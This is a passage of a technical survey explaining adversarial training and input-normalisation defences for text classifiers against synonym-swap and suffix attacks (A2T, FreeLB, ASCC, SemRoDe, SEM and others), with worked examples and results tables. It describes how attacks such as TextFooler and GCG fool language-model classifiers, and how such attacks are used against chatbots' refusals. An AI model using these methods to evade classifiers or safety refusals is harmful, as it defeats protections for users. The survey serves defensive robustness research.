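Ivgi and Berant compared the offline and online procedures on two sets of film reviews and a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages. In their online version, each training batch was half original texts and half fresh attacks on the current model. Online training made the models substantially more robust than offline augmentation did, but it took much longer.

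The researchers also tried a method that used no attack. For each training text, a program made four or eight copies with randomly chosen synonyms, without using the model. This worked at least as well as offline augmentation, and training was about ten times faster. Much of the benefit of the offline method may therefore come from showing the model more synonyms, and little from searching for the most damaging ones.

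### A2T

Yoo and Qi designed A2T, short for "Attacking to Training", to make repeated attacks affordable. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* describes the procedure:

1. Train the model on the original texts for one epoch, which is one pass through the training data.
2. Shuffle the training texts and attack them one after another. Keep the successful attacks and skip the failures, until the number of adversarial examples reaches 20% of the size of the training set or the texts run out.
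3. Train on the original texts and the adversarial examples together for one epoch, with α set to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 twice more, each time attacking the latest version of the model.

Attacking between epochs is a compromise. Image researchers usually create new adversarial examples for every batch, but text attacks rely on additional networks, such as sentence encoders, which use GPU memory that the model also needs. The Universal Sentence Encoder alone can take up to 9 gigabytes.

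The attack resembles TextFooler, with three changes to make it faster. First, it ranks words by gradient instead of by deletion. A word's importance is the sum of the absolute values in the gradient of the loss at its embedding. In the HotFlip example, the gradient at "funny" was (0.8, −0.5), so its importance would be 1.3.

Second, the program finds and stores each word's 20 nearest neighbours in the synonym embeddings in advance. Third, it checks sentence similarity with DistilBERT, which needs about a tenth of the memory of the Universal Sentence Encoder. Replacements must also have the same part of speech as the original word, and Yoo and Qi let the attack change at most 10% of the words.

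A2T took 5,988 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews, about a third of the 17,268 seconds TextFooler took. Gradient ranking accounts for about three quarters of the time saved.

These are the results for BERT, in percent, when the same attack was run against models with and without A2T training:

| Dataset | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, A2T | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, A2T |
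|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 42.9 | 12.7 | 94.0 | 94.5 |
| Short film reviews | 20.9 | 13.2 | 85.4 | 85.6 |
| Yelp | 25.4 | 11.5 | 96.3 | 96.7 |
| SNLI | 53.3 | 15.6 | 90.3 | 90.2 |

RoBERTa improved by similar amounts, and its clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.4 points. The attack success rates were fairly low even before the defence, because Yoo and Qi used the stricter similarity rules that Morris and colleagues recommended.

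Some of the improvement comes from having more training data of any kind. Yoo and Qi also trained BERT on texts machine-translated into German and back. On IMDB, this cut the attack's success rate from 42.9% to 33.1%, even though the texts were generated without using the classifier. On SNLI, it lowered the rate only to 48.3%, so A2T's advantage there was much larger.

A2T seems to work partly by making the model represent an original text and its adversarial version more similarly. Yoo and Qi measured the distance between BERT's internal summaries of the two, and the average distance was smaller with A2T training for all six attacks they checked.

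Testing a model only on old adversarial examples can overstate its robustness, so it matters to attack the finished model afresh. Yoo and Qi gave the A2T model IMDB adversarial examples that had fooled the ordinary model, and it labelled 94.6% of them correctly. The old examples would therefore fool it on about 2% of reviews (5.4% of the 42.9% on which the original attack succeeded), but a new attack succeeded on 12.7%.

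The attack finds fewer adversarial examples as the model improves. IMDB has 20,000 training reviews in this experiment, so the 20% target is 4,000 examples per epoch. If the attack succeeds on 42.9% of reviews, the program has to attack about 9,300 to reach that target. At 12.7%, attacking all 20,000 would yield only about 2,500 examples. The real yields were probably lower, since the attack gets fewer queries per text in training than in these tests. This shortage may help explain why raising the target above 20% didn't make the model more robust.

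A model trained on one attack's output should do well against that attack. *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (2022) compared several families of methods and found that training on attacked texts gave the best protection. It attributes this result to the use of the same attack in training and testing, which is possible only with these methods.

### When replacements change the meaning

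Yoo and Qi also tried a version of A2T that replaces words with ones BERT suggests to fill a blank, as the BAE attack does. Training with this version protected models against its own attack. On IMDB, the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 76.6% to 48.3%. But clean accuracy dropped for both models on all four datasets, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, with the largest losses on SNLI.

The likely reason is that such suggestions can fit the sentence but change its meaning, as noted in the first section. In the film review, BERT might replace "surprise" with "disappointment". Both are nouns, so the part-of-speech rule allows the swap. If the swap also passes the similarity check, the training data will contain "The film is a warm and funny disappointment" labeled "positive".

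The objective makes such errors especially harmful, because the more confident the classifier is in the right answer, the harder training pushes it towards the wrong one. If the classifier correctly gives this sentence only a 0.1 probability of being positive, the loss is 2.3, more than twice as high as for "cordial and comical".

Yoo and Qi found a further hint that this was happening. RoBERTa is usually the better model, and on every dataset it resisted the embedding-based attack better than BERT but did worse against the version that used BERT's suggestions. They suggest that when a replacement changed the correct label, RoBERTa more often predicted the new label, and the test counted these correct answers as errors.

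Synonyms from embeddings can cause the same problem, though less often. Ivgi and Berant found that TextFooler had changed "compelling" to "unconvincing" in a positive review. They used stricter filters for their own training examples and asked people to check that the labels were still correct.

### SP-Defense

A2T looks for synonyms that fool the model. SP-Defense, by Xu and colleagues, instead targets the weakness that their SP-Attack exploits, which is that a single word can often flip a label. It alters training sentences in three ways:

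- Random augmentation replaces one randomly chosen word with a random word from the model's vocabulary.
- Gradient-based augmentation estimates how every possible one-word replacement would affect the probability of the correct label, and makes the one with the lowest estimate.
- Special word augmentation inserts a word that is much more common under another label, in place of a randomly chosen word. To qualify, the logarithm of its frequency must be higher by more than 1, which means that the word is at least 2.7 times as frequent if the logarithm is natural.

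The gradient estimate is the same as HotFlip's, so it takes little enough computation to use on a whole training set. The special words cover a gap in the other two methods, which can insert only words in the classifier's vocabulary, while an attacker can also use words outside it.

Suppose "Nasdaq" is five times as common in business news as in sports news. The program may then put "Nasdaq" into a sports report and keep the label "sports". The model learns that "Nasdaq" alone doesn't determine the topic.

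In each batch, half of the sentences receive the gradient-based change. For each of the others, the program chooses at random among the original sentence, a random replacement and a special word. If the three are equally likely, about a sixth of the batch is unaltered text. Xu and colleagues start from a finished classifier and train it this way for another 20,000 batches of 32 sentences.

They then ran SP-Attack against the new classifiers. The table gives the attack's success rates in percent. SST-2 is another set of sentences from film reviews.

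| Dataset | BERT before | BERT after | DistilBERT before | DistilBERT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 82.7 | 33.7 | 89.9 | 43.1 |
| Film reviews | 93.5 | 61.8 | 73.2 | 73.4 |
| SST-2 | 82.1 | 68.8 | 85.1 | 73.0 |
| Hate speech | 92.1 | 64.4 | 94.2 | 68.4 |

On average, the attack success rate fell by 30.4 points for BERT and about 21 for DistilBERT. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.3 points, and it rose slightly on AG News. AG News may have gained the most because its topics rarely depend on a single word, so the model can safely learn to rely less on any one.

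The exception is DistilBERT on film reviews, which SP-Defense did not improve. This combination had started with the lowest attack success rate of the eight. Training with random replacements alone raised the rate to 92.2%, and A2T raised it to 88.8%, so SP-Defense at least did not make the classifier more vulnerable, as the other methods did. The reason for this pattern is unclear.

Random replacement alone reduced SP-Attack's success rate against BERT on AG News from 82.7% to 66.2%. This was about a third of the reduction that SP-Defense achieved, and the difference also helps to show what the gradient adds.

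### Making word importance agree

A model can classify both the original and attacked versions of a text correctly, but for different reasons. *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?* (Chen and Ji, 2022) describes a model that labelled a review correctly because of the word "clever", and the attacked version correctly because of the neutral word "cinema". Such a model is likely to fail when the synonym used in the attack appears in another review.

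The FLAT method gives every word in the vocabulary an importance score between 0 and 1, which is the same in every text. During training, the program hides words at random, and a word's score is the probability that it stays visible. In the finished model, the program multiplies each word's embedding by its score. If "funny" has a score of 0.9 and "comical" has a score of 0.4, the network receives the embedding of "funny" at 90% of its original size and that of "comical" at 40%.

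FLAT adds a penalty for such differences to the usual losses on original and attacked texts:

γ × the sum of |φ(original word) − φ(replacement)| over all replaced words,

where φ is the importance score and γ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose "warm" scores 0.8 and "cordial" 0.3. For "The film is a cordial and comical surprise", the sum is then 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. Training lowers it by bringing the scores of each pair closer together, and the new scores then apply wherever these words occur. Another term keeps the scores from all drifting towards 1, since they would then no longer separate important words from unimportant ones.

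Chen and Ji run three to five rounds, each time attacking the latest version of the model and then retraining it. They compare FLAT with ordinary adversarial training over the same number of rounds. This table shows BERT's percentage accuracy under attack by TextFooler, which also supplied the training examples. TREC is a set of questions to sort into six types.

| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | FLAT |
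|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 12.4 |
| IMDB | 3.8 | 23.3 | 28.4 |
| AG News | 11.8 | 30.7 | 32.3 |
| TREC | 37.6 | 40.0 | 55.0 |

FLAT did better than ordinary adversarial training in all 32 combinations of model, dataset and attack, though sometimes by less than 0.2 points. The penalty was important to these gains. With an older type of network on SST-2, removing it lowered accuracy under attack from 17.8% to 10.0%.

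Chen and Ji also checked whether the models relied on the same words in both versions of a text. They ranked the words in each version by their influence on the prediction and measured how well the two rankings agreed, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. For BERT on AG News, agreement was 0.39 without a defence, 0.25 after ordinary adversarial training and 0.45 with FLAT. In this case, ordinary adversarial training made the predictions more robust but the word rankings less consistent.

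Even with FLAT, BERT mislabelled more than 70% of IMDB reviews under attack. This figure is not directly comparable with A2T's much better result on the same dataset, because Chen and Ji used TextFooler with its default settings. Those settings permit many changes that A2T's attack would reject, including some that alter the meaning.

### Ignoring changes that matter

All of these methods teach a model to keep its answer when words change. The main risk is that the model learns this too well and becomes obstinate, as defined in the previous section.

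SP-Defense is somewhat concerning because none of its three changes comes with a check on meaning. After training, BERT's rho on film reviews was 99.8% for training sentences, so almost no word in the vocabulary, even one like "awful", could make the model change its label for one of them. Rho was 83.1% on test sentences, which suggests the model had partly memorised the training sentences. Xu and colleagues didn't report how often the model missed a real change of label.

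In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Hannah Chen, Yangfeng Ji and David Evans measured this drawback. They trained BERT and RoBERTa with SAFER, which replaces words with random synonyms throughout training. (A later section covers SAFER's proofs of robustness.) After each epoch, they ran two attacks. One swapped words for synonyms and succeeded if the model changed its answer. The other swapped a single word for its antonym and succeeded if the model kept its answer.

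They chose tasks with pairs of sentences because replacing one word with its antonym usually changes how the two sentences relate. In one example, a model had to determine whether two questions about the difference between analog and digital systems had the same meaning. After the attack changed "difference" to "sameness" in one of them, the model still classified them as duplicates with 97.6% confidence.

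As the models became more robust to synonyms, they became less sensitive to antonyms. On MNLI, a dataset similar to SNLI, 15 epochs of SAFER cut the synonym attack's success rate against BERT from 36% to 11%, but the antonym attack's success rate rose from 56% to 63%. For RoBERTa, the latter rose from 56% to 67%. Clean accuracy changed by less than two points, so it was a poor indicator of this problem. Smaller training batches made the imbalance worse.

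The remedy is to train on both kinds of change. For each text, a program makes one version with synonyms and one with an antonym. Let d(s) be the distance between the model's internal representations of the original and the synonym version, and d(a) the distance between those of the original and the antonym version. The more successful of two variants adds this loss to the ordinary one, multiplied by a weight:

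max(0, d(s) + m − d(a)).

The loss is zero only when the antonym version is farther from the original than the synonym version by at least the margin m. If m is 1, d(s) is 0.2 and d(a) is 0.3, the loss is 0.9. If training changes d(s) to 0.1 and d(a) to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.3. Computing the loss doesn't require the new correct label of the antonym version, only the information that this version should no longer count as similar to the original.

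These are the results for BERT, in percent. Lower is better for both attacks.

| Training | MNLI: antonym attack | MNLI: synonym attack | Duplicate questions: antonym attack | Duplicate questions: synonym attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.5 | 36.6 | 44.9 | 21.2 |
| A2T | 56.5 | 21.7 | 36.3 | 14.7 |
| SAFER | 63.3 | 10.6 | 50.1 | 4.8 |
| Balanced | 34.3 | 25.7 | 16.2 | 15.7 |

Balanced training produced classifiers that withstood both attacks better than ordinary training did, with almost the same accuracy on clean text. But it protected much less against synonyms than SAFER did.

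A2T had better results than SAFER. It made BERT no more vulnerable to antonyms on MNLI and less vulnerable on duplicate questions. For RoBERTa, the antonym attack's success rate rose by one to two points. The effect on vulnerability to antonyms therefore seems to depend on the kind of adversarial training. A2T's stricter similarity rules and use of fewer altered texts may explain the difference, but the experiment didn't test this.

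It is also uncertain how far the results apply to classifiers of single texts. Swapping "warm" for "cold" in the film review gives "The film is a cold and funny surprise", and people might disagree about whether that is still positive. The researchers also tried toxicity detection, where an attacker can change the correct label by adding toxic words. Even without any defence, the models almost always failed to detect the change, so there was no trade-off to measure.

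### Larger language models

Most of these experiments used BERT or models of similar size. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, 2024) trained classifiers from two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The Pythia classifiers had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The researchers made each classifier by replacing a language model's final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a label.

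Howe and colleagues' attacks add a short string of words or word fragments to the end of the text instead of swapping synonyms. Their main attack, GCG, starts with ten arbitrary fragments and uses gradients to improve them one at a time. An added string is less likely than a bad synonym to change the correct label, and they checked a sample of the altered texts by hand.

Larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On IMDB, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

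Howe and colleagues then ran adversarial training in rounds of 1,000 examples. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computing power in total, because they use more of it on each example.

Howe and colleagues also compared the computing power that attackers and defenders need. For every model size they studied, the attack's success rate rose if both sides doubled their computing power. As an illustration, if the computing power an attacker needs grows with the square root of the defender's, a defender who uses four times as much forces the attacker to use only twice as much to keep the same success rate. The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew, so they think defence might eventually need less computing power than attack. Their result may not apply to synonym attacks, where the need to preserve meaning limits what an attacker can gain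 from a longer search.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* adapts the training objective to models that output a score, such as those that rank search results by relevance. An attacker wants to raise the score of an irrelevant text. For small edits and gradient-guided swaps, the penalty is

w × max(0, score of the altered text − score of the original)²,

where w is a weight. If a swap raises a passage's score from 0.3 to 0.5, the penalty is 0.04w, and if the score stays the same or falls, there is no penalty. The altered text needs no label of its own, but the method assumes that the edit hasn't made the text more relevant.

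The researchers combined several kinds of alteration, choosing one at random for each text to save computing power. The combination could make the models more robust than a single method did, even against the attack that method targeted. It could also improve their performance on unaltered text.

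## Training against shifts in word embeddings

Searching for replacement words that fool the classifier is slow, and the replacements sometimes change the text's correct label. Many developers therefore alter the word embeddings of the training text instead of the text itself. A program can change the numbers in an embedding by any amount, and the gradient shows which small change would raise the classifier's loss fastest.

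### A gradient step in place of a word search

For each text, the training program looks for the shift in the embeddings that raises the loss most. It then adjusts the model to lower the loss at that shift. The objective is

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(X + δ, y) ],

where X holds the embeddings of the text's words, y is the correct label and θ stands for the model's parameters. The shift is δ, its length is ‖δ‖, and the radius ε is the greatest length allowed. The average runs over the training texts.

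The usual way to find the shift is projected gradient ascent, which repeats the update

δ ← Π(δ + α · g/‖g‖).

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the shift, and α is the step size. Dividing g by its length leaves only its direction. If the new shift is longer than ε, the projection Π shrinks it to length ε.

For example, a text might consist of the single word "funny", with the two-number embedding (0.2, 0.9) from the first section. If the gradient points in the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and the radius and step size are both 0.5, the first step gives the shift (0.3, 0.4), whose length is 0.5. If the gradient at the new point has the direction (1, 0), the second step changes the shift to (0.8, 0.4). Its length is now about 0.89, which exceeds the radius, so the projection shrinks it to about (0.45, 0.22).

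A shifted embedding may match no real word. The first step moved "funny" to (0.5, 1.3), where the nearest word is still "funny", 0.5 away, followed by "amusing" at 0.54, so no attacker could type a word with that embedding. An attacker could use "comical", but it lies 0.58 from "funny", outside the ball. A model can therefore be trained on impossible changes but not on some of the possible ones. Researchers have tried to fix this by choosing the search region to suit the substitutions that attacks make.

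### A ball around the original: FreeLB and FreeLB++

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, limited the shifts to a ball. They argued that no known method reliably replaces words without changing the text's label unless people check the results, and that small shifts avoid this problem. The ball's radius limits the combined length of the shifts to all words. If the eight words of the film review shared a limit of 0.5 equally, each could move by only 0.18.

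For each batch of training texts, FreeLB works as follows:

1. Start from a small random shift.
2. Run the model on the shifted embeddings. One backward pass gives both the gradient for the model's parameters and the gradient for the shift. Store the first and use the second to update the shift.
3. Repeat step 2 until it has run K times, then update the model once, using the average of the K stored gradients.

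Standard projected gradient training updates the model using only the final shift. FreeLB also uses the intermediate shifts, which adds almost no computation, but it still needs K passes through the network where ordinary training needs one.

Zhu and colleagues were interested in accuracy on unaltered text, not security. Adversarial training usually makes image classifiers less accurate on unaltered images, but FreeLB raised BERT's average score on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. They also called their embedding attacker strictly stronger than one limited to real text, but this is true only for substitutions that fit inside the ball of permitted embedding shifts.

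Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, suspected that the ball was too small. Their version, FreeLB++, drops the projection. Each step can lengthen the shift by at most α, so the number of steps now limits how far the search can go: with a step size of 0.1, it can move about 0.3 in three steps and 1.0 in ten. They used 30 steps for AG News and 10 for IMDB. FreeLB++ has no synonym list of its own, so its main test is against an ordinary word-level attack. These are BERT's accuracies in percent, before and during an attack by TextFooler:

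| Training | AG News, clean | AG News, attacked | IMDB, clean | IMDB, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5 | 19.1 | 92.1 | 10.3 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 93.0 | 29.4 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 93.2 | 45.3 |

In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues varied FreeLB's radius. Accuracy under attack rose from 30.5% at a radius of 0.01 to 36.1% at 0.1 and 45.8% at 1, where the limit no longer had any effect. Clean accuracy fell by half a point.

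Accuracy under attack peaked at 30 search steps and then declined, perhaps because the shifted texts no longer resembled real ones. Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024) checked this in *SemRoDe* by converting shifted embeddings back into the nearest words. After about 30 steps, a news item about the golfer Tiger Woods contained the phrase "strong lost partners love the majors". In their own tests on short film reviews, FreeLB++ raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler only from 13.8% to 16.4%, so the large gains on news and IMDB may depend on the data or the settings.

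### The space between synonyms: ASCC

A ball extends equally in all directions, but a word's synonyms lie in only some of them. In *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) replaced the ball with the convex hull of the synonyms, which is the smallest region that contains all their embeddings and the straight line between any two of its points. With three synonyms in two dimensions, it is a triangle.

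Each point in the hull is a weighted average of the synonyms' embeddings:

v = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w_T e_T, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1.

For example, weights of 0.2 on "funny", 0.3 on "amusing" and 0.5 on "comical" give the point (0.38, 0.62). The region contains every allowed substitute, including "comical", but not the impossible point (0.5, 1.3).

Dong and colleagues' method, ASCC, searches for the most damaging weights. It computes them from unrestricted numbers u by the softmax formula,

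w_j = exp(u_j) / (exp(u₁) + … + exp(u_T)),

which always gives positive weights that add up to 1. The program can therefore take gradient steps on u without leaving the hull, and it needs no projection. It takes ten such steps for each batch.

Most points in a hull still match no word. ASCC discourages them by penalizing the entropy of the weights, −Σ w_j log w_j, which is zero when one word has all the weight. The mixture above has an entropy of 1.03. Weights of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.95 would lower it to 0.23 and put the point almost on "comical". The penalty affects only the search for the damaging mixture.

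The model then trains to label the original correctly and to give the mixture a similar prediction. The second part of the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions, which is zero when they are identical. If the model gave the original review a 0.96 probability of being positive and the mixture 0.41, the divergence would be 0.71.

The researchers tested ASCC against PWWS and against the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues, which evolves a population of texts. Both attacks used the same substitution list as the defence. The table gives accuracy on IMDB in percent. (An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a text word by word.)

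| Model and training | Clean | Genetic attack | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, ordinary | 88.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| LSTM, ball around each word | 84.6 | 20.1 | 11.7 |
| LSTM, ASCC | 82.5 | 79.0 | 77.1 |
| BERT, ordinary | 92.2 | 16.4 | not reported |
| BERT, ASCC | 77.5 | 70.2 | not reported |

The hull protected the LSTM far better than the ball did, even though Dong and colleagues tried several radii for the ball and reported the best result. Clean accuracy fell by 6 points for the LSTM and almost 15 for BERT. The entropy penalty, which keeps the search near real words, also helped. In a test with another type of network, it raised accuracy under PWWS from 61.6% to 75.7%.

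Much of the protection is in the embeddings. A mixture depends on all the synonyms in it, so each training step adjusts all their embeddings, whereas with a ball it adjusts only the original word's. When Dong and colleagues put ASCC's finished embeddings into a new LSTM, froze them and trained the rest in the ordinary way, the new model's accuracy under the genetic attack was 73.4%, compared with 7.9% with standard embeddings. This fits the earlier finding that synonyms with scattered embeddings make a classifier vulnerable.

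### Random mixtures: Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, also train on mixtures of synonyms, but they start from random mixtures. They draw the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random sets of positive numbers that add up to 1. One parameter controls how even the weights are. Low values usually put nearly all the weight on one word, and high values give nearly a plain average. Low values worked better, probably because the resulting mixtures resemble real substitutions.

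The region is larger than ASCC's because it includes synonyms of synonyms. Suppose "comical" is on the synonym list for "funny", and "ludicrous" is on the list for "comical" but not for "funny". Training on "funny" can then include some "ludicrous" in the mixture, though with less than half the expected weight of a direct synonym. Training covers these words because the finished classifier also mixes each word it receives with that word's synonyms. If an attacker has already changed "funny" to "comical", the classifier's mixture may contain "ludicrous".

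Training starts from a random mixture and takes several gradient steps on the mixture's weights to raise the loss. The model trains on every mixture along the way, as in FreeLB. To classify a new text, the program makes 16 randomly mixed copies and averages the predictions, giving more weight to the confident ones.

On IMDB, the method raised an LSTM's accuracy under the genetic attack from 0.0% to 77.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 89.8% to 88.2%. Under the same attack, ordinary adversarial training reached 32.0%, and replacing words with random synonyms during both training and classification reached 8.1%. On AG News, the LSTM's accuracy under attack rose from 9.8% to 89.5%. As with ASCC, the attacker and defender used the same list, which held eight neighbours for each word.

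Zhou and colleagues then removed one component at a time, using a version that scored 75.4% on IMDB under the genetic attack:

| Component removed | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|
| Synonyms of synonyms | 30.4 |
| Gradient steps on the weights | 40.8 |
| Updating all the synonyms' embeddings together | 62.6 |
| Averaging over mixed copies | 66.0 |

The wider region mattered most, and random mixing without the gradient steps gave much weaker protection.

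ASCC scored 76.7% with an LSTM against the same unrestricted form of the genetic attack, so it was about as robust as the Dirichlet method. The Dirichlet method had higher accuracy on unaltered text (88.2% compared with 82.5%), but it has to run the classifier 16 times for each text.

Li and colleagues compared the Dirichlet method and ASCC with FreeLB++ on BERT. When the first two were given TextFooler's synonym list, their accuracy under TextFooler on AG News was 44.9% and 39.0% respectively. FreeLB++ reached 51.5% without any list. This counts against the idea that a region built from synonyms should work best. However, Li and colleagues developed FreeLB++ themselves and took the other methods' settings from the original papers, which had mostly used smaller networks.

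### Aligning clean and attacked texts: SemRoDe

SemRoDe uses real word substitutions but applies its correction inside the network. Formento and colleagues point out that swapping a word can move its embedding far outside the small balls commonly used to bound such shifts. They found that attacked texts form clusters in BERT's internal representations, separate from the clean texts that the final layer has learned to classify.

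Their method runs an attack such as TextFooler on a tenth of the training texts. It then trains the model with the loss

L(clean texts) + λ · D(clean representations, attacked representations),

where D measures the distance between the two groups and λ sets its weight. The representations are the numbers that BERT passes to its final, label-choosing layer, with one list for each text.

The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy. It maps every representation into a space with many more dimensions, averages each group there and takes the squared distance between the two averages. In practice, a program gets the same result from a similarity function k, which is 1 for identical representations and approaches 0 as they move apart:

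D = average k within the clean group + average k within the attacked group − 2 × average k between the groups.

Suppose each representation is a single number, the clean texts are at 1 and 3, and both attacked texts are at 2. Both groups average 2, but only the clean group is spread out. With k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2), the average of k is 0.57 within the clean group, 1 within the attacked group and 0.61 between the groups, so D is about 0.35. D would be zero if the attacked texts were also at 1 and 3.

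D would still be zero if the two attacked texts had changed places, because it compares groups and ignores which attacked text came from which original. An attacked positive review could therefore end up among clean negative ones without increasing D. Formento and colleagues recognise that ignoring the labels may limit the method and suggest aligning each class separately.

SemRoDe raised BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 13.8% to 39.0% against TextFooler, the attack that supplied its training examples. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by 0.2 points. Adding an ordinary loss on TextFooler's examples gave only 18.4% under attack, so the gain came mostly from the distance term. The choice of distance was also important, since using a straight-line distance gave 8.0% accuracy under attack, which is worse than with no defence.

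SemRoDe was also faster than FreeLB++, which trains with many gradient steps. SemRoDe took 3.4 times as long as ordinary training, including the time for the attack, while FreeLB++ took 12.7 times as long. This is partly because SemRoDe attacks the texts only once, as in offline augmentation.

### Changing words or changing embeddings

Enes Altinisik and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, first posted in 2022. They trained BERT on IMDB and on short film reviews in seven ways. Three methods, including A2T, used word substitutions. Two used shifts in the embeddings; one was projected gradient training, and the other was a variant that penalises differences between the predictions for original and shifted texts. The last two added reworded texts before training began, without attacking the model. One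 of these was back-translation, which Yoo and Qi also tried, where a text is translated into another language and back.

The researchers attacked each model with TextFooler, BAE, PSO and A2T's attack. The table shows the average success rate of the four attacks and the clean accuracy, in percent, for five of the eight models:

| Training | Attack success, IMDB | Attack success, short reviews | Clean accuracy, IMDB | Clean accuracy, short reviews |
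|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.8 | 62.0 | 93.5 | 85.3 |
| Back-translation | 41.6 | 56.5 | 93.4 | 85.0 |
| Word substitution (A2T) | 59.5 | 56.1 | 92.6 | 83.6 |
| Word substitution (BERT-Attack) | 52.6 | 56.1 | 92.6 | 84.6 |
| Embedding shifts (projected gradient) | 66.2 | 60.5 | 93.8 | 86.6 |

Training against embedding shifts gave little or no protection, and TextFooler's success rate on IMDB rose from 80.6% to 94.7%. But projected gradient training produced the best clean accuracy on IMDB and on short reviews. The IMDB model also scored 92.1% on Yelp reviews, which it had not seen in training, compared with 91.2% for ordinary training and 90.0% for A2T. Projected gradient training on IMDB took 158 minutes, compared with 79 for ordinary training and about 1,600 for A2T.

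Altinisik and colleagues attribute the robustness of word-substitution training to the match between the attacks used in training and testing, but this can't fully explain the results. On IMDB, back-translation gave the best protection even though it copies no attack, and A2T made the model easier for TextFooler to fool. The researchers attribute the loss of clean accuracy to the mislabelled substitutions described in the previous section.

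To explain why training against embedding shifts improves clean accuracy, the researchers looked at individual neurons in models trained to identify parts of speech. They listed the neurons most closely linked to each part of speech and checked which words activated them most. For the adjective neurons, 6 of 10 of these words were adjectives after projected gradient training, compared with 2 of 15 after ordinary training. The researchers concluded that the neurons had become more specialised. But the evidence is mixed, because the match for past-tense verbs fell from 5 of 5 words to none of 5.

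The poor robustness is probably due largely to how small the shifts were. Altinisik and colleagues used a radius of 0.003 and three steps. Li and colleagues' smallest radius was more than three times as large, and their results improved greatly when they removed the limit. The comparison therefore shows that tiny shifts don't protect a classifier against word substitutions, but not whether larger ones would.

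### Combinations and cheaper alternatives

Altinisik and colleagues suggested combining the approaches, and *MixAT* (2025) does this for chatbots that should refuse harmful requests. It rewrites the request and then searches for a damaging shift around the rewritten version, so the search starts from a text that an attacker could send. The paper reports that training on shifts alone fails to cover paraphrased requests, which agrees with Altinisik and colleagues' result on a different task.

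Other recent work tries to avoid the computation that repeated gradient steps require. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a competition on separating an argument's logic from its content, tried FreeLB on a smaller model. The model scored 57.53, the same as with a penalty for inconsistent predictions that takes less computation, so the team dropped FreeLB when it moved to a larger model. The competition score doesn't measure resistance to word-level attacks.

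Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, use no adversarial examples at all. Their module, PURE, takes the final-layer vectors of a text's words and finds the one direction that accounts for most of their size. It then removes that part from each vector:

x ← x − (x · v)v,

where v has length 1 and points in the dominant direction. If v is (1, 0), the vector (0.9, 0.2) becomes (0, 0.2). Wang and colleagues expect the remaining information to be spread more evenly, which should leave fewer directions in which a small change can flip the label. Across eight datasets, PURE resisted attacks better than the other defences on most tasks and had similar clean accuracy. Removing more than one direction made clean accuracy drop sharply.

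In *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a version of this step to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 language model. They combined it with two defences that can reject an input when the model's prediction seems uncertain, and trained a small network to choose which of the three to rely on for each input. The combination worked better than any of the three alone. They still used FreeLB as a baseline, with radii between 0.15 and 0.6, which is 50 to 200 times the radius Altinisik and colleagues tested.

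## Normalising the text before it is classified

A defender can normalise text before classifying it, so that the original and altered versions reach the classifier as nearly the same input. If "funny" and "comical" both become "funny", swapping one for the other does not affect the prediction. Adversarial training instead leaves the attacker's wording in the input and trains the model to classify it correctly.

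### One code for each group of synonyms

SEM, the method in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, replaces every word with a code that the word shares with its close synonyms. A program works out the codes in advance, using embeddings adjusted to keep synonyms together and antonyms apart. A word's synonyms are its ten nearest neighbours, provided they lie within a distance of 0.5. The program goes through the vocabulary from the most common word to the rarest and treats each word as follows:

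1. If the word already has a code, skip it.
2. If any of its synonyms has a code, copy the code of the closest one. Otherwise, the word becomes its own code.
3. Give the same code to all of the word's synonyms that still lack one.

Suppose the program reaches "warm" before any of its synonyms. "Warm" becomes its own code, and "tender" and "heartfelt" receive it too. The encoder then turns both "The film is a tender and funny surprise" and "The film is a heartfelt and funny surprise" into "The film is a warm and funny surprise". The classifier gets the same input for all three sentences, so it gives them the same label. Developers train the classifier in the ordinary way, but on encoded text.

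The third step can add words to a group that aren't real synonyms. Suppose "sentimental" lies 0.4 from "heartfelt" but too far from "warm" to count as its synonym. When the program reaches "sentimental", it gives the word the same code as "heartfelt", which is "warm". It then gives that code to "mawkish", which lies 0.4 from "sentimental". Now "The film is a mawkish and funny surprise" also becomes "The film is a warm and funny surprise". Critics use "mawkish" as a complaint, but the classifier can't learn this because the encoder removes the word from every text.

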